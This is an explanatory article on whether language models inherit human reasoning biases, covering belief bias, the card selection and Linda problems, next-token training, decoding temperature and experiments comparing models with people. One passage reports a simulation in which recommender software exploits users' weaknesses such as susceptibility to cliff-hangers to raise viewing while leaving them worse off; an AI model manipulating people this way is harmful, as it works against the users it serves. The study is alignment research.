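# Do neural networks trained on human text inherit human cognitive biases, and how can they be taught logical inference?

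## What is a human reasoning bias, and what would it mean for a network to inherit one?

Language models are artificial neural networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. They learn mostly from text written by people. People reason badly in some predictable ways, and their errors end up in their writing, so a network trained on that writing may learn the errors too. Anyone who wants to use such a network for mathematics, law or medicine also needs to know how to make its logical inferences dependable.

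A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a stated norm of logic, probability or rational choice. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly because the phone rang has made a mistake but not shown a bias, because nobody could have predicted whether the total would be too high or too low. The norm matters as much as the regularity, because without a norm an unusual answer can't be called an error.

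### Validity

For deductive reasoning the usual norm is validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Whether the premises are in fact true does not come into it. Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each of the form all, no, some or some-not, make this easy to see:

> All mammals live on land.
> All whales are mammals.
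> Therefore, all whales live on land.

The argument is valid even though its conclusion is false. If both premises were true, all whales would have to live on land. A valid argument with a false conclusion always has at least one false premise, and here the first premise is false.

An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, all dogs are animals; some animals are brown; therefore, some dogs are brown. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises allow for the possibility that every brown animal is a bear.

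Much everyday deduction uses "if" rather than "all" or "some". *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) illustrates this with the premise that if a certain man has measles, then he has a fever. Four patterns of inference start from this conditional, and each adds a different second premise.

| Pattern | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
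| Modus ponens | He has measles | He has a fever | Yes |
| Modus tollens | He has no fever | He does not have measles | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | He has a fever | He has measles | No |
| Denying the antecedent | He does not have measles | He has no fever | No |

A man with flu is a counterexample to both invalid patterns. He has a fever but not measles, which is consistent with the conditional but makes both conclusions false.

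The same meta-analysis, which pooled 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, found that 42% of people drew all four inferences, 18% drew only the two valid ones, and 11% drew only modus ponens. These percentages exclude the few people who did not draw even modus ponens. The 42% may have reasoned correctly, because all four patterns are valid if "if" means "if and only if", and people often take it that way in conversation. An answer that is wrong in textbook logic can therefore come from a different reading of the sentence, and researchers disagree about whether textbook logic is the right norm for such sentences.

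### Belief bias

A content effect is a change in people's answers to a logic problem caused by what its sentences are about rather than by its logical form. The best-known kind is belief bias. People tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable and invalid when it is not. Psychologists began reporting this bias in the 1920s, but often used badly worded problems or omitted statistical tests. Later work relies on the experiments in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983).

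In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates read passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles, with two premises embedded in each. Their instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if a given conclusion necessarily followed. The valid problems had the form "No A are B; some C are B; therefore, some C are not A". The invalid problems kept the same premises but reversed the conclusion to "some A are not C".

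Cigarettes supplied one set of materials. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. The premises would hold just as well in a world where every addictive thing was an expensive cigarette. By swapping the terms, the experimenters could also make a valid argument with the believable conclusion and an invalid one with the unbelievable conclusion, so that logic and belief varied separately. These are the shares of people who accepted each kind of argument as valid:

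| Type of argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

A perfect logician would accept the arguments in the top two rows and reject those in the bottom two. Someone who judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were believable would accept just the first and third rows. The students' answers fell between these two patterns. They were sensitive to logic, but in the first experiment they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions exactly as often as valid ones.

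Belief also mattered more when the argument was invalid. In the third experiment, the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was 61 points for invalid arguments and 38 for valid ones. Evans and colleagues could not determine why. One possibility is that an invalid conclusion does not contradict the premises, so people feel free to rely on what they already believe. Another possibility involves the sentences themselves. Raters had put the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have pushed people more strongly toward accepting conclusions than toward rejecting them. The size of a belief effect depends on the sentences used, which matters when comparing a model tested on one set of problems with people tested on another.

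Distracting prose and unclear instructions do not explain the students' mistakes well. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without the surrounding prose and did no better. In the third, the instructions told people to say "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end.

Some participants also thought aloud as they worked. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who went from the premises to the conclusion. Working through the premises helped but did not eliminate the influence of belief, since the people who did so still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

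### The card selection task

In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised the most heavily studied puzzle in the field. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule.

The logically correct choice is to turn the A and the 7, the cards that could break the rule. An odd number behind the A would break it, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning the 4 can't test the rule, because no letter on its back would break it. Recognizing that the 7 matters takes something like modus tollens (if the rule holds, a card without an even number has no vowel), whereas picking the 4 looks more like affirming the consequent.

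Five of the 128 students to whom Wason first gave the problem got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021). The most common answer, at 46%, was the A and the 4, and another 33% chose the A alone. Some students turned over the 7 at Wason's request and found an A on the back, but still insisted that they hadn't needed to turn it over.

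Performance depends a lot on the subject matter. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card stands for a drinker. Most people now see that they should check the beer drinker and the under-age customer. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and found the correct pair in 19% of selections with abstract rules, 29% with everyday rules (such as ones about destinations and means of transport) and 64% with rules about what people may or must do. These percentages are shares of only the four most common selections, so the true success rates were lower.

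This is a content effect that helps people, unlike the one in the cigarette problems. But the bar problem isn't fully comparable to the one with letters and numbers, because the tasks are arguably different. With letters and numbers, people test whether a rule is true, while in the bar they take the rule as given and look for someone breaking it.

### The Linda problem

The third experiment concerns probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

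The norm is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which says that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda must be at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, 85% chose feminist bank teller. They attribute this to people judging probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description fit her better, even though it cannot make it more probable.

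A fair objection is that people may hear "bank teller", next to "feminist bank teller", as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of closing that gap:

- Asking people to rate each statement on a scale, instead of choosing between them, left the error at 82%.
- Rewording the short statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement brought it down to 57%.
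- Asking which statement people would rather bet on, with $10 to win if it proved true, gave 56%.
- Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and who used the rating scale, made the error 36% of the time.

So the error is robust, but there is no single human rate for it. A model that gets the Linda problem wrong half the time does much better than the first group of undergraduates and rather worse than the graduate students.

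Students of other eras and countries make the same errors. Bruckmaier and colleagues gave versions of these puzzles to 2,643 pupils in Luxembourg, mostly 16 to 18 years old. Only 14% solved the abstract card task, and 29% solved a version about letters and postage. On a version of the Linda problem that asked them to rank three statements, 16% answered correctly.

### Base rates, anchors and frames

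Experiments on models often use three other biases from the same tradition.

Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People read an uninformative description of a man called Dick and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether they had been told that engineers made up 70% or 30% of his group.

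Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. Macmillan's *Judgmental Heuristics*, a textbook table, gives the standard example: people estimating what percentage of the world's nations is African stay too close to the number they started from, even when it is irrelevant.

Framing is a shift in preference caused by describing the same options differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 152 people chose between two programs to fight a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 lives. Of these, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, preference shifted toward the gamble.

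### How developers build a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, books and code, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. It measures only how well the network predicts the text, so truth and validity matter only when they help predict what somebody wrote.

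The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers address this by fine-tuning it. They can train the model further on chosen examples that pair a request with a good reply, using the same next-token penalty as before. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they have people judge which replies are better, train a second network to predict those preferences, and then adjust the model until its replies score well.

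When a model is trained with rewards for checked answers, no person judges its individual replies. The model attempts a problem many times, usually writing out its steps, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to passing answers more likely. Nobody has to supply an example of good reasoning, and reasoning that no person would write earns full reward if the answer is right. This kind of training is mostly why reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. People still choose the problems and decide what counts as correct.

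Real training is messier than this. Developers alternate the later stages, and text that other models wrote now turns up in pretraining as well.

### Three claims about a model's errors

People who say that a model "has human biases" may mean that it makes reasoning errors, that its errors tend in the same direction as human errors, or that they do so because the model learned from human text. Only the last is a claim of inheritance. These claims need quite different evidence, and researchers can easily demonstrate one but report another.

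Showing that a model makes errors is fairly simple. It requires problems with agreed correct answers, enough of them to rule out chance, and preferably wording that was not in the model's training data, because the famous puzzles are widely available online with their solutions.

An overall score cannot show whether a model has belief bias. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the four kinds of argument in the table on belief bias. A model that always answers "valid" gets half of them right. So does a model that judges only by whether the conclusion is believable, and so, on average, does random guessing. Only the second of these has belief bias. To detect it, an experimenter has to keep the form of the argument fixed, change the content, and see whether the errors shift toward the believable answer, as people's do. Ideally, people answer the same items, because people's results vary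 so much with the materials.

Many model errors would fail this test. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates mistakes that people typically avoid from mistakes that resemble known human biases. Some cases fall between the two. For example, older information in a prompt can interfere with retrieving a newer update. This happens to people too, but the survey reports that it affects models far more.

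The claim about cause is hard to establish because a model's biases can have sources other than human text. Song and colleagues list human errors in the pretraining data as one source of cognitive biases in models, along with the design of the network and the people who rate replies during fine-tuning. Many language models use causal masking, which means that the computation at each position can draw only on the text before it. This can produce a preference for items in certain places in a list, whatever the training data contain. A model could therefore show an order effect that looks human without having learned it from people. The raters' biases are human, but they reach the model through ratings and not through the text it learned to predict.

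A less obvious possibility is that a learner comes to rely on plausibility because doing so usually works, even if it never saw a person reason badly. In ordinary life, an absurd conclusion is a good sign that something is wrong with the argument, since a valid argument can reach a falsehood only from a false premise.

The most direct way to test for inheritance is to change the training text, keep the network design and the later training stages the same, and see whether the bias changes. This is expensive for large models. A cheaper check is to look for the bias in the base model, before any fine-tuning. If the bias is already there, the raters didn't introduce it, but the network's design or the usefulness of plausibility could still explain it.

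## Why might training on human text pass on human errors?

The argument for inheritance is that human text contains systematic errors and pretraining rewards a network for matching human text, so the trained network reproduces the errors.

*CogBias* (2026), which measures cognitive biases in language models, assumes the first premise. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further than the conclusion and holds that models often show the biases in a more extreme form than people do. Much of the research on removing bias also assumes that models inherit it from their training text. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) summarizes this view as "corpora are the source, models are the inheritors" but argues that geopolitical bias, at least, comes from later training.

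A network can match the statistics of its training text exactly and still give better or worse answers than the people who wrote the text, so the match does not by itself show that the network shares their errors.

### Why the best predictor copies error rates

Suppose that many writers have discussed an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. In 30% of these passages the writer goes on to say that the conclusion follows, and in 70% that it doesn't. What probability should a network trained on these passages give to the wrong answer, that the conclusion follows?

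Write p(y) for the share of writers who continue with y, and q(y) for the probability that the network gives to y. Whenever a writer continues with y, the network incurs the penalty −log q(y). Its average penalty is therefore

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term on the right, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the writers are, and training can't lower it. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], is the divergence of the network from the text. It is zero when the network's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies, and positive otherwise. So the best predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of exactly 30%. A network that is more logical than the writers does worse:

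| Probability the network gives to the wrong answer | Average penalty (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 30% | 0.611 |
| 10% | 0.765 |
| 1% | 1.389 |

A network that ruled out the wrong answer altogether would incur an infinite penalty the first time a writer gave it.

### From probabilities to answers

The network only produces probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick an answer. If 30% of writers endorse an invalid conclusion and the network predicts this perfectly, sampling, which picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, is never wrong in this case. But if 60% of writers endorse the invalid conclusion, sampling is wrong 60% of the time and greedy decoding is always wrong.

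A setting called temperature (T) covers the range between these methods. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 this changes nothing, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

| Writers who make the error | Model's error rate at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

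The same training can thus copy, remove or amplify an error, depending on whether most writers make it and on a setting chosen after training.

In the first of the experiments on belief bias by Evans and colleagues, most students accepted arguments with believable conclusions, valid or not, and rejected those with unbelievable conclusions. If a model learned from text whose writers judged arguments at the same rates, greedy decoding would make it do this every time. Its answers would depend only on whether the conclusion was believable, although the students' judgments had also depended on logic. Just under half of the students accepted the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In the third experiment just over half of the people did, and at that rate the model would accept those arguments too, so a modest change in the human rate can reverse the model's answer.

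### How often do writers make these errors?

Those rates come from laboratories, but the first premise is about text, where the rates may differ. People draft and edit much of what they publish. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that people craft a lot of online text over hours or days, whereas a participant in an experiment answers on the spot. A network that learned about Wason's cards from psychology textbooks would also encounter the correct answer far more often than Wason's students gave it.

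People seldom write out syllogisms in full. Someone arguing in a newspaper usually leaves a premise unstated and rarely says whether the conclusion follows. So there may be very little text that directly shows how people judge validity, and a network has to extrapolate from other kinds of text.

Framing effects are even harder to find in text. Neither choice in the disease problem was an error by itself, and the bias appeared only when comparing two groups who had read different descriptions. In ordinary text, it would have to appear as a slight tendency across many passages by different people.

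None of this refutes the premise, because people do commit fallacies in comment threads, advertisements and political speeches, and networks learn from all of these. But the size of an error in the laboratory is weak evidence of how often it appears in the training text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the difference between a frequency of 40% and 60% can determine whether the network makes the error.

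### Do real networks copy the frequencies?

The derivation describes a perfect predictor. To test actual networks, Krestnikov (2026) trained them from scratch in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only copied frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

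Comparing the correct solution with a single mistake can overstate a network's preference for correctness. Suppose the network gives half of its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over ten mistakes. The correct solution is then ten times more likely than any one mistake, even though the network is equally likely to be right or wrong. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the mistakes that the program generating the problems could have made.

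When the mistakes were random, correct solutions made up 59% of the total for a network of 86 million weights, so it had filtered out some of the error. When all the mistakes followed one consistent false rule, the figure fell to 49%, and it stayed within a point of 50% in larger networks of up to 3 billion weights. The network then favored whichever kind of solution was more common. It rated the false solution as likelier in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

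Cognitive biases are systematic by definition, so they look more like the consistent rule than the random mistakes. This supports the inheritance argument only loosely, because the networks are tiny by commercial standards, the subject is formal mathematics, and the truth did have some advantage over one consistent rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify.

Networks also make mistakes that no writer made. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent arbitrary facts at some minimum rate, however good its training data. Arbitrary facts are those, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at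 least 20% of birthdays wrong. So a model's false statement doesn't prove that somebody wrote it. But Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Logical validity is also systematic, so their proof doesn't explain why a model would reason badly.

### Predicting an error and being prone to it

Yudkowsky mainly argues that pretraining rewards networks for predicting human error, which is different from being liable to it. An actress who knows someone well enough to foresee his mistakes can make them when she plays him on stage, but this doesn't show that she is as error-prone as he is. Predicting text can also take more ability than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors. A network that processes this text from left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes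 next.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than humans. Some readers objected to his further claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. In the comments on his post, one argued that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, a task with no obvious ceiling either, so comparing the two makes little sense. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that imitation sets a limit. Another reader saw no reason to expect that real networks, with limited size and data, would ever predict that well.

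The point about limits is sound but helps less with inherited bias, because the actress still gives the wrong answers. Sampling from a perfect predictor produces human errors at human rates, whatever else the network could do. If the network has learned both the right answer and the fact that people often miss it, another prompt or a little more training might be enough to bring out the right answer. That won't work if it has learned only the wrong one. We can't tell from the training objective alone which of these has happened, and *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues against inferring how a system thinks from the task that shaped it.

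### When a model outperforms its writers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which a model can do better than every person whose output it learned from. They first described a case in which it can't. If all the writers deal with the same questions, a perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the writers' own. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the writers' scores, which can't exceed the best writer's score.

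Lowering the temperature removes that limit, because it works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on only the moves and results of online chess games. One network was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at around 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions where a typical player might blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the better move got the most votes.

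A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger players making more similar choices, so there was less disagreement for voting to resolve. They also stress that the method removes errors and does not produce new kinds of reasoning.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a more extreme example. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The correct answer could be the most common one even if only 20% of the experts gave it, because the wrong answers were spread over so many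 alternatives.

Errors from belief bias don't scatter in this way. People who accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable all make the same mistake, and a question about validity has only one wrong answer. A vote among people who share the bias therefore reproduces it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that nonexperts often share misconceptions, and they describe another way a model can do better.

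### Which writer to continue

A model can give some writers more weight than others, because the text so far carries information about who is writing. Suppose that half of the people who discuss an argument are logicians, who get it wrong 5% of the time, and half are casual writers, who get it wrong 55% of the time. The overall error rate is 30%, as in the first example. If the prompt reads like a page from a logic textbook, the chance that the writer is a logician might be 90%. The best predictor then gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. If the prompt reads like a quarrel in the comments under a video, and the chance of a logician is only 5%, the probability of the wrong answer is 52.5%. Greedy decoding would then give the wrong answer every time, even though the network's weights are the same.

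Abreu and colleagues show that this requires training text in which, on average, the writer who is better at answering a question is also more likely to have written about it. They tested this with simulated experts who knew between 1% and 10% of the facts. The model became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to subjects they knew. The advantage shrank when they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

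People write more about their own fields, which helps a model trained on their text answer questions about law or chemistry. It is less clear that most people who write "therefore" use it correctly.

A model's own output also becomes part of its context. One reader of Yudkowsky's post, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gave the example of a model annotating a chess game. The model might write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, then continue as if it had, making more and more mistakes. People who write chess books don't do this, so the model doesn't inherit this kind of failure from them, even though it comes from the same next-token training.

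### Two other explanations for human-like errors

A model can show the same bias as people without having copied their reasoning. It may instead acquire beliefs from text that interfere with its logic. For example, a network may learn that whales live in the sea because this helps it predict sentences about whales. When it later judges an argument that concludes that whales live on land, this knowledge can conflict with what it has learned about syllogisms.

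Belief bias could then arise even from text in which every argument is sound, and there is a separate theory of how this might happen. The bias should also depend on what the network believes. A network trained on books from a fictional world where whales walk on land should find the whale argument easy and struggle with one that concludes whales swim. Copying predicts this only if those books also contain reasoning biased by their world's beliefs.

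The other alternative is that models lean towards likely strings of words, whether or not anybody believes them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive this from Bayes' rule. To continue a text, a model has to find the output that maximizes P(output | input), and this is the same as maximizing

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the task, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Many tasks have only one right answer. For these, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because it is zero for every other output. But a network only estimates the first factor, so some wrong answers keep a little probability, and common wrong answers have an advantage over rare ones.

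Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the network's estimate of fit is 0.9 for the correct conclusion and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times more common as a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 and 2, so the correct conclusion gets a probability of only 31%. If the network gets better at the task and its estimates become 0.99 and 0.01, the correct conclusion rises to 83%, still below the 99% it would get if both sentences were equally common.

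McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on tasks in which probability should not matter. One was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. How common the task was also mattered. Both models did much better with a shift of 13 places, a popular way of hiding spoilers online, than with a shift of two, which is no more complicated. When GPT-4 had to undo a shift of 12 in one case, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of the correct answer, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

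Copying human errors doesn't explain these mistakes. Few people would write about the apocalypse because they had miscounted letters, and anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained specifically to reason. It did much better overall than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

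Either beliefs or common wording could be interfering with a network's logic, and it is difficult to tell which because believable sentences are usually also common ones. Popular misconceptions offer one test, since they are false but often repeated. If a network has learned that a misconception is false, interference from beliefs should make it less likely to accept that conclusion, while interference from common wording should make it more likely to. An experimenter can also state a familiar truth in unusual words, which should weaken the effect of wording but leave the effect of belief unchanged.

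An early experiment on five small models, with between 110 million and 1.5 billion weights, suggests that much of the apparent bias in models of that size came from surface features of the text. On a version of the Linda problem, the models chose whichever option came first. They seemed to do well when the first option was the one that mentioned only the job, which they strongly preferred, but they switched when the experimenter swapped the two. They also displayed something like the halo effect, in which one good quality of a person makes people think well of that person's other qualities. Given a favorable description, the models continued in a favorable tone, and slightly more so as they got larger. Keeping the same tone is a good way to predict text and doesn't require an opinion about the person.

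### Labeling an error as an error

An actress can play someone's mistakes without adopting them because she knows they are mistakes. AI safety researchers have studied a related problem in systems that try to learn what people want by observing what they do. People's behavior reflects their preferences, but also their failures to act on them. Someone who finishes a packet of biscuits may have wanted them all, or may have wanted to stop after two. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) builds on an earlier proof that preferences and irrationalities together contain more information than behavior does, so they can't be inferred from behavior alone. A system that mistakes an irrationality for a value will pursue it.

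The solution is to supply some of the missing information. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggested labeling a few examples, such as by pairing a scenario that illustrates anchoring with the statement that anchoring is a bias. A system that generalized correctly from these labels could represent an error without adopting it.

Gorman and Armstrong argue that giving an AI system knowledge of human biases is more dangerous than giving it knowledge of human values, because the system can use knowledge of biases to exploit people. In their simulation, software recommends videos to users who are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or plays on weaknesses such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. Software with information about both preferences and weaknesses got users to finish 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something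 else. Software that chose videos only by users' preferences got them to finish 46% and left them better off. This result is partly built into the simulation, because its users get no benefit from videos that exploit them. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) concludes that it is better for a system to learn preferences labeled as preferences than biases labeled as biases.

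Next-token prediction involves no labels that distinguish errors from sound reasoning. If a network gives a fallacy and a sound step the same probability, it incurs the same penalty whichever one appears in the text. Sometimes the text itself contains a label, as when a psychologist describes a behavior and calls it a bias, but a model may not use it. In the early experiment on small models, the experimenter tried to prevent the halo effect by starting the prompt with a definition of it and the sentence "I am trying to avoid this bias," but this made no difference.

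Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran a similar test on two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They tested for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The models had to accept or reject bets on a coin toss, with $6 to win and between $2 and $10 to lose. With no other text in the prompt, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people and treated it as a bias. With an abstract that reported hardly any loss aversion, it was 1.04. Qwen's answers moved in the same direction but much less.

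The models seem to have adopted the behavior even though it was labeled a bias, but the prompt had told them to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer like the people in the paper. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran another experiment without that instruction, in which the prompt described how people had bet in a fictitious study. Both models again followed the people, about equally whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583, but this prompt didn't call the behavior a bias. Both experiments also tested only text in the prompt, and a label in the training text might work differently.

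## Do language models make the same mistakes in deductive logic as people?

Language models from 2022 and 2023 made many of the same mistakes in deduction as people, often on the same problems. They also avoided some common human errors and made others that people rarely make. In a more recent test of everyday reasoning, the strongest models made far fewer errors than people, and some weaker models gave more humanlike answers than the strongest ones did.

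### Measuring a content effect

Logic and belief agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion, or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one. They conflict in the other two cases. The size of a content effect is

accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The students in the first experiment by Evans and colleagues can serve as an example. Accepting a valid argument is correct, and so is rejecting an invalid one, which gives these accuracies:

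| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% (agree) | 46% (conflict) |
| Invalid argument | 8% (conflict) | 92% (agree) |

The students averaged 92% when logic and belief agreed and 27% when they conflicted, a content effect of 65 points. The effect would be 100 points for someone who judged only by believability and zero for a perfect logician. It would also be zero for someone who called every argument valid, so it means little without the overall accuracy. The effect also has to be small on any task that nearly everyone gets right.

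### The same problems for people and models

The most detailed comparison comes from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, which they later published in revised form as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They gave logic problems to five language models and to 985 people in the UK, whom they recruited online. The problems were new and covered three tasks:

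- Completing a comparison. After "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are", the choices were "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The second is correct, although it is false in reality.
- Judging syllogisms. There were twelve sets of four arguments. Each set used the same three terms (such as reptiles, animals and flowers) to make valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.
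- Selecting cards, as in Wason's puzzle. Twelve rules were realistic, such as that passengers traveling outside the US must have shown a passport. Twelve were arbitrary, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion.

Each task also had a version with invented words, such as "vuffs" and "feps", that nobody has beliefs about. Each person answered only one question from each task, so people had little chance to improve with practice.

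Three of the models, Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, were base models. The other two, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the models wrote no reasoning, and the researchers calculated the probability each model gave to each permitted answer. For syllogisms and cards, they treated the answer whose probability rose most when they added the question to the prompt as the model's answer, so that an answer would not be chosen just because it was a common phrase.

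On the comparisons, people and models were nearly always right, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. Without the instructions, though, at least one model, Chinchilla, did noticeably worse when the correct answer contradicted facts about the world.

Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models showed a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues mostly plotted their accuracies on charts, but their statistical analysis implies these figures for three of the models:

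| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31 points |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58 points |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 points |

When logic and belief conflicted, PaLM 2-M scored far below chance, so belief influenced its answers more than logic did. More accurate models were not always less biased, since Flan-PaLM 2 beat Chinchilla on both kinds of problem but had a larger content effect.

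Like the students tested by Evans and colleagues, people in this experiment tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, and paid more attention to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. GPT-3.5, Flan-PaLM 2 and the larger PaLM 2 model did the same, but Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M did not. Even among problems of the same type, models tended to do worse on the arguments that people more often got wrong.

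Invented words did not make the problems easier for GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, as they should have if beliefs were only interfering with otherwise good logic. Both models strongly tended to call arguments with invented words valid, regardless of their form. The PaLM 2 models were more sensitive to logic in these cases.

Chinchilla was less biased, and did far better than chance, when it had to pick the valid conclusion from all the possible ones instead of judging a single argument. People are also less biased when they choose between a valid argument and an invalid one. Showing Chinchilla five solved examples first reduced its belief bias only slightly.

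### Confidence and response time

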